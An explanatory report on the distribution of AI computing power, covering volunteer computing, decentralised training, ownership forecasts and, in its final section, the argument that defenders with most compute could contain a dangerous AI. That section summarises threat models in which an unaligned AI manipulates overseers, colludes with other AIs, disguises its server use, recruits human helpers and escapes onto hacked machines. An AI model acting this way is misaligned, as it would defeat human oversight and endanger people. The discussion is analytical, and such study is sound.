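Consumer devices may have about half of the world's peak computing speed, but it is spread over billions of machines. How useful this is depends partly on whether people can combine the machines. Combining them has been fairly easy when each machine could work alone for hours, and very hard when they had to keep exchanging results.

### Volunteers and miners

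The University of California, Berkeley, launched SETI@home in 1999, and more than five million people eventually joined. The program on each volunteer's computer downloaded a short stretch of recordings from a radio telescope, searched it for signals from another civilisation and sent back a brief report. Each computer worked independently, so one that was slow or switched off didn't hold up the others. The project stopped sending out work on 31 March 2020.

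Folding@home, founded in 2000, simulates how proteins move. A single computer would need thousands of years for some of these simulations, so researchers found ways to divide them into short, independent pieces. A volunteer's machine contacts the servers only to collect a piece of work and to return the result, tens of minutes to a few days later (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021, *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*).

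Folding@home had about 30,000 devices in early 2020. It then turned to the virus that causes COVID-19, and within three months it had over a million. Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (2020) quotes the project's 13 April announcement that it had reached about 2.4 exaFLOPS (2.4 × 10^18 operations per second), more than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined.

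That figure was a high estimate because the public total included every machine that had returned work in the previous 50 days (Shilov, 2020, *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale*). Zimmerman and colleagues counted only machines active within three days and assumed they were slow, old models. They estimated a peak of 1.01 exaFLOPS from about 280,000 graphics processors and 4.8 million CPU cores. The comparison with supercomputers is also inexact, because the TOP500 test uses 64-bit numbers and Folding@home mostly needs 32-bit ones. At 16 bits, Summit alone had a higher peak than either figure for Folding@home.

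Even during this surge, Folding@home attracted only 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's graphics cards, if as many were in use in 2020 as in 2025 (100 to 250 million). IPS News reports that the project still ran out of simulations to hand out and that incoming results overloaded its servers. In *2020 in review, and happy new year 2021!*, Folding@home thanked Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, among others, for helping to expand its servers.

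Cryptocurrencies have gathered far more hardware by paying its owners. Bitcoin machines repeatedly guess numbers until one passes a mathematical test, and the owner of the first machine to succeed earns new coins. The guesses are independent, so the machines hardly need to communicate. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) values the network's equipment at about $30 billion, based on what one mining company, IREN, pays to add capacity. IREN's figures also imply that the network draws about 14 gigawatts, nearly half of what all the AI chips sold through 2025 need.

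Almost no Bitcoin mining equipment can run AI, because its chips can do only the mining calculation. Payment attracted hobbyists and also companies such as IREN, which is publicly listed and has its own data centres. Bitcoin shows that money can bring together a lot of privately owned hardware, but the hardware may not stay in homes. Criminals have gathered millions of machines without paying, by infecting them with software that links them into "botnets".

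### Why training is harder

Each step in training a model depends on the one before. In the usual method, every machine has a copy of the model and uses its own batch of text to calculate how each parameter should change. The machines then average their changes, and none can start the next step until the averaging is finished.

For a model with 10 billion parameters, one full set of changes in 32-bit numbers takes up 40 gigabytes. Epoch AI gives 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed. Sending one set at that speed takes 89 minutes, compared with 0.8 seconds over a data-centre link that carries 400 gigabits per second. Averaging usually requires each machine to send about twice this amount, so the full exchange would take about three hours from home and 1.6 seconds in the data centre.

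In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model of this size, over the internet. Each participant had a server with eight H100s, which took about 23 seconds per step. If a three-hour exchange had followed every step, the servers would have been idle 99.8% of the time. Epoch AI estimates that ordinary training of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years over home connections.

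Home computers also join and leave during a training run. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, note that even Meta's Llama 3 run, on 16,384 H100s in a data centre, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta could replace a broken chip and restart from the last saved copy, but volunteers leave so often that a run that had to restart after each departure would make little progress. Memory is also an obstacle, because training a model takes several times as much as running it.

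### Training with less traffic

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, reduces the traffic by letting machines work alone for longer:

1. Each participant starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. It trains its copy for many steps, perhaps 500, without contacting anyone.
3. It subtracts the new parameters from the old ones to find the total change.
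4. The participants exchange these totals, average them and use the average to update the shared model.
5. Everyone starts again from the updated model.

If the 10-billion-parameter model's machines exchange changes every 500 steps, the 89-minute upload averages about 11 seconds per step. In the original tests, quality fell only slightly at that interval.

Participants can also shrink each upload. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so each block shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold reduction. Each participant's machine kept a record of what it left out and added it to the next round's changes. With this compression, a home connection could send the 10-billion-parameter update in 36 seconds.

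Exchanging changes less often keeps the machines busier but can make the model worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports tests over connections of 100 megabits per second. When the machines exchanged changes every 100 steps, they were busy 36% of the time. When they did so every 1,000 steps, they were busy 85% of the time, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 18.7 to 28.2. Adding participants also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI calculates that going from one participant to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. If the trend continued, 10,000 participants would need six times as much computing power as a single data centre to reach the same quality.

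DiLoCo still requires each participant to have enough memory for the whole model. The start-up Pluralis Research instead divided an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven stages, each small enough to fit on a gaming card. Each machine runs text through its stage and sends the results to a machine handling the next stage. Those results would normally total 671 megabits at a time, which would take over three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. Avraham and colleagues designed the model so that the 5,120 numbers describing each token can be reconstructed from 51, which cuts the traffic about 100-fold.

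This method should work better with larger models. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the calculation within them, so machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting. However, the Pluralis team set the minimum connection speed at 200 megabits per second, more than three times the typical home upload speed.

### The largest runs

Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token of text, which makes it possible to compare runs of different designs.

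| Run | Parameters | Training compute, operations | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants over the internet |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | On average 17 participants at a time, with at least eight B200 chips each |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines over 40 days, mostly with consumer cards |
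| Marin, 2026 (planned total) | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 2.5 × 10^24 | Donated chips |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Not public | About 5 × 10^26 | xAI's own data centre |

Covenant-72B was open to anyone with suitable hardware, and at least 70 participants contributed over the run. It used Bittensor, a network that rewards contributors with cryptocurrency. But the participants were not using home computers. Eight Nvidia B200 chips cost about $300,000 at the prices Epoch AI uses for the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

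Lidin and colleagues report that participants spent only 70 seconds exchanging changes for every 20 minutes of computing, and that each could download at no more than 500 megabits per second. This is hard to reconcile with the compression they describe, because one participant's update would be about 16 gigabits, and downloading 19 other updates at that speed would take ten minutes. If the limit applied to each of the eight chips separately, the download would take about 75 seconds, close to the reported 70. In that case, a single home connection would be much too slow for a run like this.

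The finished model scored 67% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. That was slightly above the 66% of Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023 and far above Consilience's 24%, which was no better than guessing. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) judges that people would have been pleased to use the finished model in 2023 or 2024. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents the Consilience run as proof that training over the internet works at this scale, and says Nous would now train several models in parallel and concentrate on quality.

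The Pluralis run is better evidence of what consumers could do. It was 63% as efficient as training on H100s in one place, and it kept going through 607 departures. It processed 170,000 tokens per second, which required about 9 × 10^15 useful operations per second, roughly what 22 H100s deliver at 40% of their 16-bit peak. However, Pluralis's own machines did some of that computation, and the company controlled who could join.

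Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes another run, a 70-day competition in 2026 to improve a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Each participant downloaded the best version so far, trained it without exchanging changes with the others, and submitted the result. A submission became the new best version if it predicted text measurably better. Only 203 of the 2,163 submissions succeeded, and the rest were discarded. The winning model still scored 75% on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B, which has more than eight times as many parameters. However, participants chose their own training text, which may have included some of the test questions.

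All these projects use far less computing than frontier training. Training Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much computing as training Covenant-72B. The cluster that trained GPT-6 Astra had about 740 times as many chips as Covenant-72B used on average. A single donor can also provide more computing than a pool of participants. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced an open project that uses chips provided by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. If Marin processes the planned 18 trillion tokens, it will use five times as much computing as Covenant-72B.

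Pooled training runs started very small but have grown quickly. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) reports that volunteers in 2021 took 22 days to train a model with 72.5 million parameters, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's size. Epoch AI found that decentralised training had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training had recently grown 5-fold a year. At those rates decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that decentralised projects can find enough hardware to do so this decade. Covenant-72B used only 1.7 times as much computing as Consilience, which supports that doubt.

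Past projects suggest how much computing a scattered network could supply. Epoch AI calculates that a network as fast as Folding@home's announced peak could perform 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, about as many as it took to train GPT-4. That assumes every operation is useful, and using the more careful estimate of the peak would more than halve the total. A network with as much money invested in it as Bitcoin could perform about 3 × 10^27 operations, enough for a frontier training run in 2025. However, its owners would have to buy AI chips, and they might well put them in data centres.

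Better methods for training across scattered computers also help the largest owners, who already have the chips. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a possible 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Google has continued to develop its DiLoCo training method, most recently in Douillard, Dubey and colleagues' *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026).

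### Running models on separate machines

Inference needs very little communication if the whole model fits on one machine, because the machine only has to receive the question and return the answer. An RTX 5090 can run a 40-billion-parameter model at no more than 90 tokens a second. At that speed, the answer takes up a few hundred bytes per second, about 1/20,000 of what a typical home connection can upload.

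Splitting one model between homes is much slower, because each token must pass through every machine in turn before the next can start. BigScience's *Petals* lets volunteers share models this way, at up to 6 tokens a second for Llama 2 70B. Machines in the same building can exchange results much faster. NVIDIA (2026) describes running what it calls frontier-class models on eight DGX Sparks, small desktop computers with 128 gigabytes of memory each. Together they have about a terabyte, enough for a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) presents software that lets a team do something similar with the mix of computers it already owns.

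Reinforcement learning can also use scattered machines, because each one can generate attempts at a task without waiting for the others. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model, used over 800 machines. Epoch AI reports that generating the attempts took four times as much computing as updating the model. The machines could use a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they kept working while a new one downloaded.

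Teams of AI agents may need even less coordination. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how Prime Intellect used AI agents to rewrite one of its programs in the programming language Rust. The job took two weeks and 200 billion tokens from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. A recording of the work shows 2,209 agents exchanging 16,758 messages, an average of fewer than eight each. Prime Intellect ran the model on its own inference service, but with so few messages the agents could have been on machines in many places.

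A small firm can therefore run thousands of agents for a few weeks without training a model or owning a large cluster, as long as it can rent the capacity. If it needs to keep its data in the building, it can run a strong open-weight model on a few desktop machines, but with far fewer agents at once.

Volunteers could do a lot of work that divides into separate tasks, such as checking thousands of programs for bugs. If they ran small models on 280,000 gaming cards, as many as Folding@home had at its peak, and each card generated 20 tokens a second, they would produce 5.6 million tokens a second. Prime Intellect's agents averaged about 165,000 tokens a second, including the text they read. But each volunteer's model would have to be small enough to run on a gaming card, and adding more volunteers would not make any of the models more capable.

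## Where ownership is heading

Nearly all new AI capacity is going into data centres, so the future distribution of computing power depends mainly on who buys and rents the chips there. Ownership is already concentrated in five companies. Use is spread more widely, but it could become more concentrated within a few years, because the computing power used by OpenAI and Anthropic has been growing faster than the world total.

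### How fast two labs could grow

In May 2026 Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, worked out what would happen if this continued. The calculation starts with the two labs using 20% of the world's AI compute, the top of an estimated range of 15% to 20%. It assumes that they quadruple their computing power every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world total triples, as it did in 2025. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, and after n years it is:

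20% × (4/3)^n

At these growth rates, the share would be 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five. It would double about every 2.4 years and reach 100% after 5.6 years, so the two rates cannot both last that long.

At first, everyone else would barely notice the two labs' growing share, because their own capacity would grow almost as fast as the total. Suppose the world starts with 100 units, of which the two labs use 20 and everyone else uses 80. Everyone else's capacity would grow 2.75-fold in the first year but only 28% in the fifth. They would end up with 3,820 units, 48 times what they started with, while the two labs would have 20,480.

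The result depends heavily on small differences in growth.

| Labs' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Time for the share to double | Share after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.6 years | Reaches 100% in 3.7 years |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 years | 84% |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 4.5 years | 43% |
| 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 4.8 years | 41% |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | Never | 20% |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | Never | 8% |

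The starting share matters less. If the labs began at 15%, they would pass 80% about a year later.

So far, 2026 looks closer to the top of the table. World capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that each lab would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. It takes this to mean that their computing power would grow roughly fourfold. By Epoch AI's later estimates, the two labs used about 18% of the capacity running in December 2025. If their computing power quadrupled in 2026 and world capacity grew 2.6-fold, their share would reach about 28% by the end of the year.

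OpenAI's own plans suggest slower growth after that. It expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 at the end of the year, its power capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, or about 3.3-fold in computing power if chips keep improving at the same rate. Against a world total that triples, a share growing at that pace would take more than six years to double. Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B* reports that the company told investors it would have 30 gigawatts by 2030. Europe 2031 projects about 370 gigawatts of AI data centres worldwide by 2031, which implies about 300 a year earlier. OpenAI would then have about 10% of the world's AI power capacity, up from 6% at the end of 2025. (Both percentages are a little low, because OpenAI's figures probably leave out cooling.)

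### When the spare capacity runs out

A lab's computing power can grow faster than the world's total only if the lab takes over capacity that others would have used, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1. Once the labs use most of the world's computing power, their share can no longer rise much, and they can grow only as fast as chipmakers and data center builders add capacity.

To keep quadrupling after that, they would need the whole industry to quadruple every year. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys about 30% more AI computing power each year, so spending would have to roughly triple annually. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $9 trillion in 2029 and $29 trillion in 2030, around a quarter of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

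The more likely result is that growth would slow but not stop. If the world total had just tripled in a year and spending then stayed flat, cheaper chips would still increase the total by about 87% in the first year, 60% in the second and 49% in the third, ignoring chips that wear out. Labs could also keep training better models with the computing power they had.

### Money, chips and power

Spending is still rising quickly. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend a total of $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Forecasts that include more companies are higher. The credit-rating firm S&P expects six companies to spend over $1.3 trillion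 in 2027, according to Jiemian News' *S&P: hyperscalers' AI infrastructure investment to exceed $1.3 trillion in 2027* (2026). Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects spending by nine companies, four of them Chinese, to rise 106% in 2026, to $957 billion, and another 60% in 2027.

A 60% rise in spending would probably mean slower growth in computing power. If each dollar again bought 30% more computing power, the companies would add about twice as much capacity in 2027 as in 2026, but to a much larger base. If the whole industry did the same, the world total would grow about 2.3-fold, down from 2.6-fold.

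The companies are also running out of spare cash. Over the 12 months to September 2026, the four that Fitzgerald tracks had $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they took in during the third quarter. S&P expects its six companies to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only in 2029. Oracle has told investors that its capital spending will fall in its 2029 financial year and that it will raise no more than $20 billion in additional financing before its 2030 financial year (Luo, 2026, *Alphabet falls more than 9% after hours*).

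Even with unlimited money, chipmakers could not expand at will. Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) analysed their limits for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress by the nonprofit AI Futures Project. Dean estimated that the chip area produced could grow 1.65-fold a year and the performance of each unit of area 1.35-fold, so total capacity would grow about 2.25-fold a year. Through 2027, the tightest limits would be on fast memory and on packaging, the step that joins memory to the processor. After that, AI would need so much of the world's most advanced chip production that growth in area would slow to about 1.25-fold a year. With better chips, annual output would then grow about 1.7-fold a year.

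Europe 2031 expects the main limit to be the supply of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. It assumes about 700 of these machines will exist by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI, they could make chips for 390 to 430 gigawatts of data centres between 2026 and 2031, a little more than the forecast requires. Europe 2031 forecasts that growth in the world's AI power capacity will slow from 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold a year by 2031.

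Electricity has so far affected where companies build more than how much they build. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of US power generation, but would be half of France's and 90% of Britain's. Developers often burn natural gas on site while they wait for a grid connection. The problem could be more serious for the US by 2031. If the country hosted just under 70% of the total given in *Europe 2031*, its AI data centres would need about 250 gigawatts, or more than 40% of current US generation on the same basis.

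Announced capacity can therefore take a long time to arrive. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. In July 2026, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracked about 2.1 million chips in projects using Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell systems. Just under 5% were running and about 80% were only announced. The index covers mainly publicised projects and misses most of the Blackwells that Nvidia had already sold, so the share of capacity that is ready is higher across the industry than in the index.

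Local opposition is unlikely to reduce data centre construction much, but it may affect who builds them. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, Schneier and Sanders find that American campaigns mostly defeat speculative proposals at an early stage, while well-funded projects get through. When officials in Saline township, Michigan, which has 3,000 people, voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle, the developers sued and got a settlement that let them build. If smaller developers lose these disputes more often than large ones, opposition could make ownership more concentrated.

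### How earlier forecasts did

Dean's forecast from April 2025 has held up well on the total, but less well on individual companies.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World total, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million |
| World total, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | About 52 million, if the 2.6-fold growth holds |
| Used by the leading lab, late 2025 | About 1.6 million H100e | 1.74 million (OpenAI) |
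| Owned by Google, end of 2025 | About 4 million H100e | 5 million |
| Owned by xAI, end of 2025 | About 1.5 million H100e | 0.55 million |

Dean projected that the world would have 100 million H100e at the end of 2027, with OpenAI using 20% and Anthropic 11%. Their combined 31% is close to the 36% that Epoch AI's formula gives for the two labs after two years. Dean also expected the leading lab to start building its own data centres in late 2026 and to own about 6% of the world's AI compute a year later.

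*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, finds that compute had grown mostly on schedule, but expresses doubt that any lab had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. *AI 2027 tracker*, an outside tally of 53 predictions, finds that increases in compute had mostly slipped. The two findings are easier to reconcile if the slippage was in the size of training runs, since the world total was slightly ahead of the forecast. In AI 2027, the leading lab was also three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the AI Futures Project put the real gap in early 2026 at two months at most, so having the most computing power had not given any lab a long lead.

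Market analysts did much worse. UKTIN's *Omdia* reports that the research firm Omdia forecast sales of AI chips for data centres to grow from $78 billion in 2024 to $151 billion in 2029. In August 2025 Omdia raised its 2024 figure to $123 billion and forecast $286 billion for 2030. Nvidia alone earned $107.6 billion from data centres in the quarter ending October 2026. That includes networking equipment, but at the same pace Nvidia would pass Omdia's 2030 figure in about eight months. In *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough*, the consultancy Creative Strategies now expects $720 billion of AI chip sales in 2027, 5.8 times an earlier forecast.

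Many of these forecasts wrongly assumed that growth was about to slow. Europe 2031 also predicts a slowdown, and this could be premature too, although the prediction is based on a count of machines that take years to build. A forecast's error on the total is also a poor guide to its accuracy on each owner's share. Dean's forecast, for example, was too low for the world total but nearly three times too high for xAI.

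### China and Europe

China had about 11% of the world's AI compute in 2026, measured by electrical power, and *Europe 2031* projects that its share will rise to about 15% by 2031. If Chinese chips still do about 40% as much work per watt as other chips in 2031, that share would give China about 7% of the world's compute measured in H100e, up from about 5% in 2026.

In the same forecast, Europe's share rises from about 5% to 8% in 2028, then falls to just above 5% in 2031. Its capacity would still grow from 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 gigawatts, with 37% of that in France, but other regions would build faster. The US would have just under 70% of total capacity and the remaining countries about 11%. The forecast assumes that companies complete most of the projects they have announced.

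An earlier draft of Europe 2031's forecast describes a more extreme forecast from the AI Futures Project, which gives the US 87% and China 11% in 2026. By the end of the decade, their shares are 84% and 16%, leaving almost nothing for other countries. The 2% left for all other countries in 2026 is less than Europe 2031 counts in Europe alone, so the two forecasts may differ in how they assign American-owned sites abroad.

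Europe 2031 also considers a more ambitious European policy that would raise the continent's share to 15% by 2031. About nine percentage points of this would come from the US and only 1.5 from China, which is making more of its own chips. Most of the extra capacity would arrive in 2030 and 2031 even if Europe had decided on the policy in 2026. Part of the plan is to attract American AI companies, so more computing power in Europe would not necessarily mean more European ownership.

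### Reasons to expect dispersal

Ownership could spread beyond the five hyperscalers because other companies are now buying chips on a large scale. In the October 2026 quarter, smaller clouds and other businesses provided about 44% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. S&P already counts SpaceX as a sixth hyperscaler. S&P Global (2026) expects AI infrastructure revenue to rise from $337 billion in 2025 to $1.2 trillion in 2030, with a growing share coming from ordinary businesses.

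But many of the new owners rent their chips to the same few labs. When SpaceX leased out Colossus 1, it became a more important supplier outside the big five, but the computing power moved from a smaller lab to a larger one. Newer labs may find it hard to compete for capacity. FutureSearch (2026) found that one of them, AMI Labs, had disclosed no dedicated capacity by late November, and noted that start-ups were finding it harder to raise money.

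If labs bought their own chips, the hyperscalers' share would also fall, but the labs would then own the chips they use. So far the labs buy little compared with what they rent. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

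These commitments could lead to dispersal if demand disappoints. By November, Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months from October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. If many did, the company might have to give up or sublet capacity, which others could rent cheaply. But the chips would probably stay with large companies. Epoch AI notes that Google and Broadcom have agreed to absorb part of the losses on some of the debt behind Anthropic's capacity if the payments stop.

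Schneier and Sanders suggest a more fundamental change, in which people need less centralised computing. Chinese labs such as Z.ai are making strong models smaller and cheaper to run, enthusiasts are shrinking open-weight models to fit their own computers, and Apple and Google provide software for running AI on phones. Schneier and Sanders think the rush to build data centres could end like the fibre-optic bubble of the early 2000s, when telecoms companies laid far more cable than they needed.

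Some evidence suggests that AI work is moving to local machines. Air Street Press projects that Apple hardware will appear in 998 AI research papers in 2026, up from 741 in 2025 and more than twice as many as AMD's AI chips. But Apple accounts for only 2% of the mentions it tracks, compared with 91% for Nvidia. Cheaper AI has also not reduced spending so far. Meta expects its personal agent, Muse, to become over ten times cheaper to run within a year, yet in October it raised the low end of its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion. People may respond to lower prices by using much more AI.

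Better home hardware would also have to arrive quickly. At the end of 2025, consumer devices had roughly half of the combined peak capacity of consumer devices and AI chips. If consumer capacity grew 25% a year and AI chip capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, the consumer share would fall to about 11% in three years. Consumers could still do most of their everyday AI work at home if small models were good enough, which would leave the labs more capacity for research or for tasks that need the largest models.

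### Figures to watch

Several regularly updated figures should show which way the market is going. The thresholds below are rough judgements.

| Figure | Latest value | Would favour concentration | Would favour dispersal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's share of AI compute in use | About 18%, December 2025 | Over 25% at the end of 2026 | Under 18% |
| Five hyperscalers' share of ownership | 71%, end of 2025 | Over 75% | Under 65% |
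| Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from smaller clouds and other businesses | 44%, October 2026 quarter | Under 35% | Over 50% |
| Price of renting AI chips | Up about 30% in 2026, as of May | Still rising, as large labs outbid others | Falling faster than chips improve |
| Delay before a home graphics card can match a frontier model | 6 to 12 months, in 2025 | Over 18 months | Under 6 months |

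If OpenAI and Anthropic rented more from neoclouds and SpaceX, or bought their own chips, the hyperscalers' share of ownership could fall below 65% while the two labs' share of use rose above 25%.

Total capital spending is harder to interpret. If it exceeds the forecasts for 2027, the labs can expand without taking capacity from others. If it stalls, everyone must compete for existing chips, and the labs with the longest contracts and the most revenue are best placed to get them.

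## The argument that defenders with more compute can contain a dangerous AI

Suppose a rogue AI, or a criminal with an AI, controls 1% of the world's computing power. According to the defender argument, everyone else can use the other 99% to contain the attacker. The argument began in 2019 as game theory about resources of every kind. Technology executives later applied it to compute, and by then a few companies owned most of it.

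### Splitting into 99 groups

The mathematics comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and the rules then divide a fixed prize among the players. The game is symmetric if no player has a special position, so two players who swapped actions would also swap shares. Taylor proved that in a symmetric game, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the prize if it knows its opponents' strategy.

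If 99 players out of 100 cooperate against the last one, k is 100 and the proof works like this:

1. The 99 learn their opponent's strategy, meaning how likely it is to choose each action.
2. Each of them chooses an action with the same probabilities, independently of the others.
3. All 100 players are now doing the same thing in a symmetric game, so each can expect 1/100 of the prize.
4. The 99 can therefore expect 99/100 between them.

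If the opponent is a group of players, the majority divides into groups of the same size.

The guarantee is weaker for smaller majorities. A reader of Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition just short of two-thirds of the players can't secure more than half the prize. Taylor also saw a problem with copying strategies in real life, because the best way to gain resources depends on a player's circumstances, such as its location.

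In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano applied the result to a world in which humans control 99% of resources and an unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from people's, controls the other 1%. If the humans split into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, they should end up with 99% of the influence over the future. The assumption in the title is that any strategy the AI could use has a counterpart that would gain a similar-sized group of humans about as much influence. That influence has to be flexible, because people don't yet know what they will want to do with it. The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory, where one player can use a strategy that would have been open to the other.

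For example, if an unaligned AI can get rich by trading shares, an aligned AI can trade the same way and give its owner the profits. Christiano was writing about money and influence in general. In 2019 governments and universities still owned about 60% of the known capacity of AI supercomputers, so "everyone else" included some powerful public bodies.

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, and thought the most important was a failure of alignment. If people can't make AI pursue their goals, building a very capable AI is a good strategy only for someone who happens to share the AI's goals. Other failures arise because people are easy to hurt or mislead. An AI could threaten to release a plague, or manipulate the person whose wishes an aligned AI follows. An agent with 1% of resources could threaten to destroy the world unless it received half, and a majority that wants to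 keep the world can't make the same threat. AIs whose goals are easy to state precisely might also join forces more easily than 99 groups of people would.

People also want to use resources for things other than gaining influence. If the AI used all its resources to gain influence and humans used only a tenth of theirs, the AI would use 1 unit for every 9.9 that humans used. Christiano wrote that the AI might then end up with about 10% of the influence, instead of 1%.

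He concluded that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to reason with. He also noted that a large majority could stop a minority from doing something bad without copying it. Most readers who answered a poll attached to the post were more doubtful, and gave the assumption less than a 50% chance of being a good enough approximation.

Wei Dai, who wrote many of the comments, doubted that an AI could stay under human direction and still keep up with one that was free to plan for itself. Dai compared this to a chess game against a superhuman AI, in which you may see your opponent getting into better positions, but the only remedy is to let your own AI choose every move. Dai also suggested that an unaligned AI might follow a long-term plan that people couldn't observe or understand. Christiano answered that defenders wouldn't have to observe the plan, because an aligned AI could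 find it by the same methods the unaligned AI used. Christiano's answer holds only if researchers can align an AI without making it much less capable.

Rohin Shah, another commenter, asked how humans would come to hold 99% of the resources in the first place. If nobody had solved alignment, he would expect unaligned AIs to have most of them. Joe Carlsmith has argued in a talk that the assumption could fail even if researchers solve alignment, because people who value beauty or the prevention of suffering might lose out to those who pursue growth and power for their own sake.

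### Hundreds of millions of copies

In 2022 the largest known AI machine still belonged to a US national laboratory, and graphics chips in homes and offices accounted for most of the world's raw computing capacity. That year Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that AI no cleverer than people could defeat humanity by outnumbering it. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same machines to run a huge number of copies.

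Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10^30 operations and that each copy would need 10^14 operations per second:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

That would be enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, a number equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

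A training run of 10^30 operations is still far off. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, enough to run only 160,000 copies for a year at Karnofsky's rate. At the end of 2025, a run of 10^30 operations would have kept all the world's AI chips busy at full speed for over nine months, so a developer able to do one would already control a large part of the world's compute. But the world now has enough AI chips to run the number of copies Karnofsky imagined. At full speed, the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 could have run 400 million copies, and OpenAI's share of those chips could have run about 35 million.

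The defender argument can still hold if a dangerous AI runs many copies of itself, because defenders with the same model and 99 times as much compute can run 99 times as many. Karnofsky replies that those copies may not be on the defenders' side. If AIs around the world have their own goals and are willing to work together, the relevant comparison is between the resources of all AIs and those of humans. In that case, a million copies that a company runs to guard its network would count toward the AIs' resources.

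Karnofsky also doubted that people could simply switch the machines off. The AIs might recruit human allies to rent property and servers for them, or make it look as if a company's servers were doing their normal work. Even if human-level AI were kept off most computers, an AI that escaped could copy itself onto hacked or rented machines, and it would have few competitors for the capacity. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who described such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." Idle computers therefore protect people only if defenders can put them to use before an attacker does.

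### Buterin's case for defensive technology

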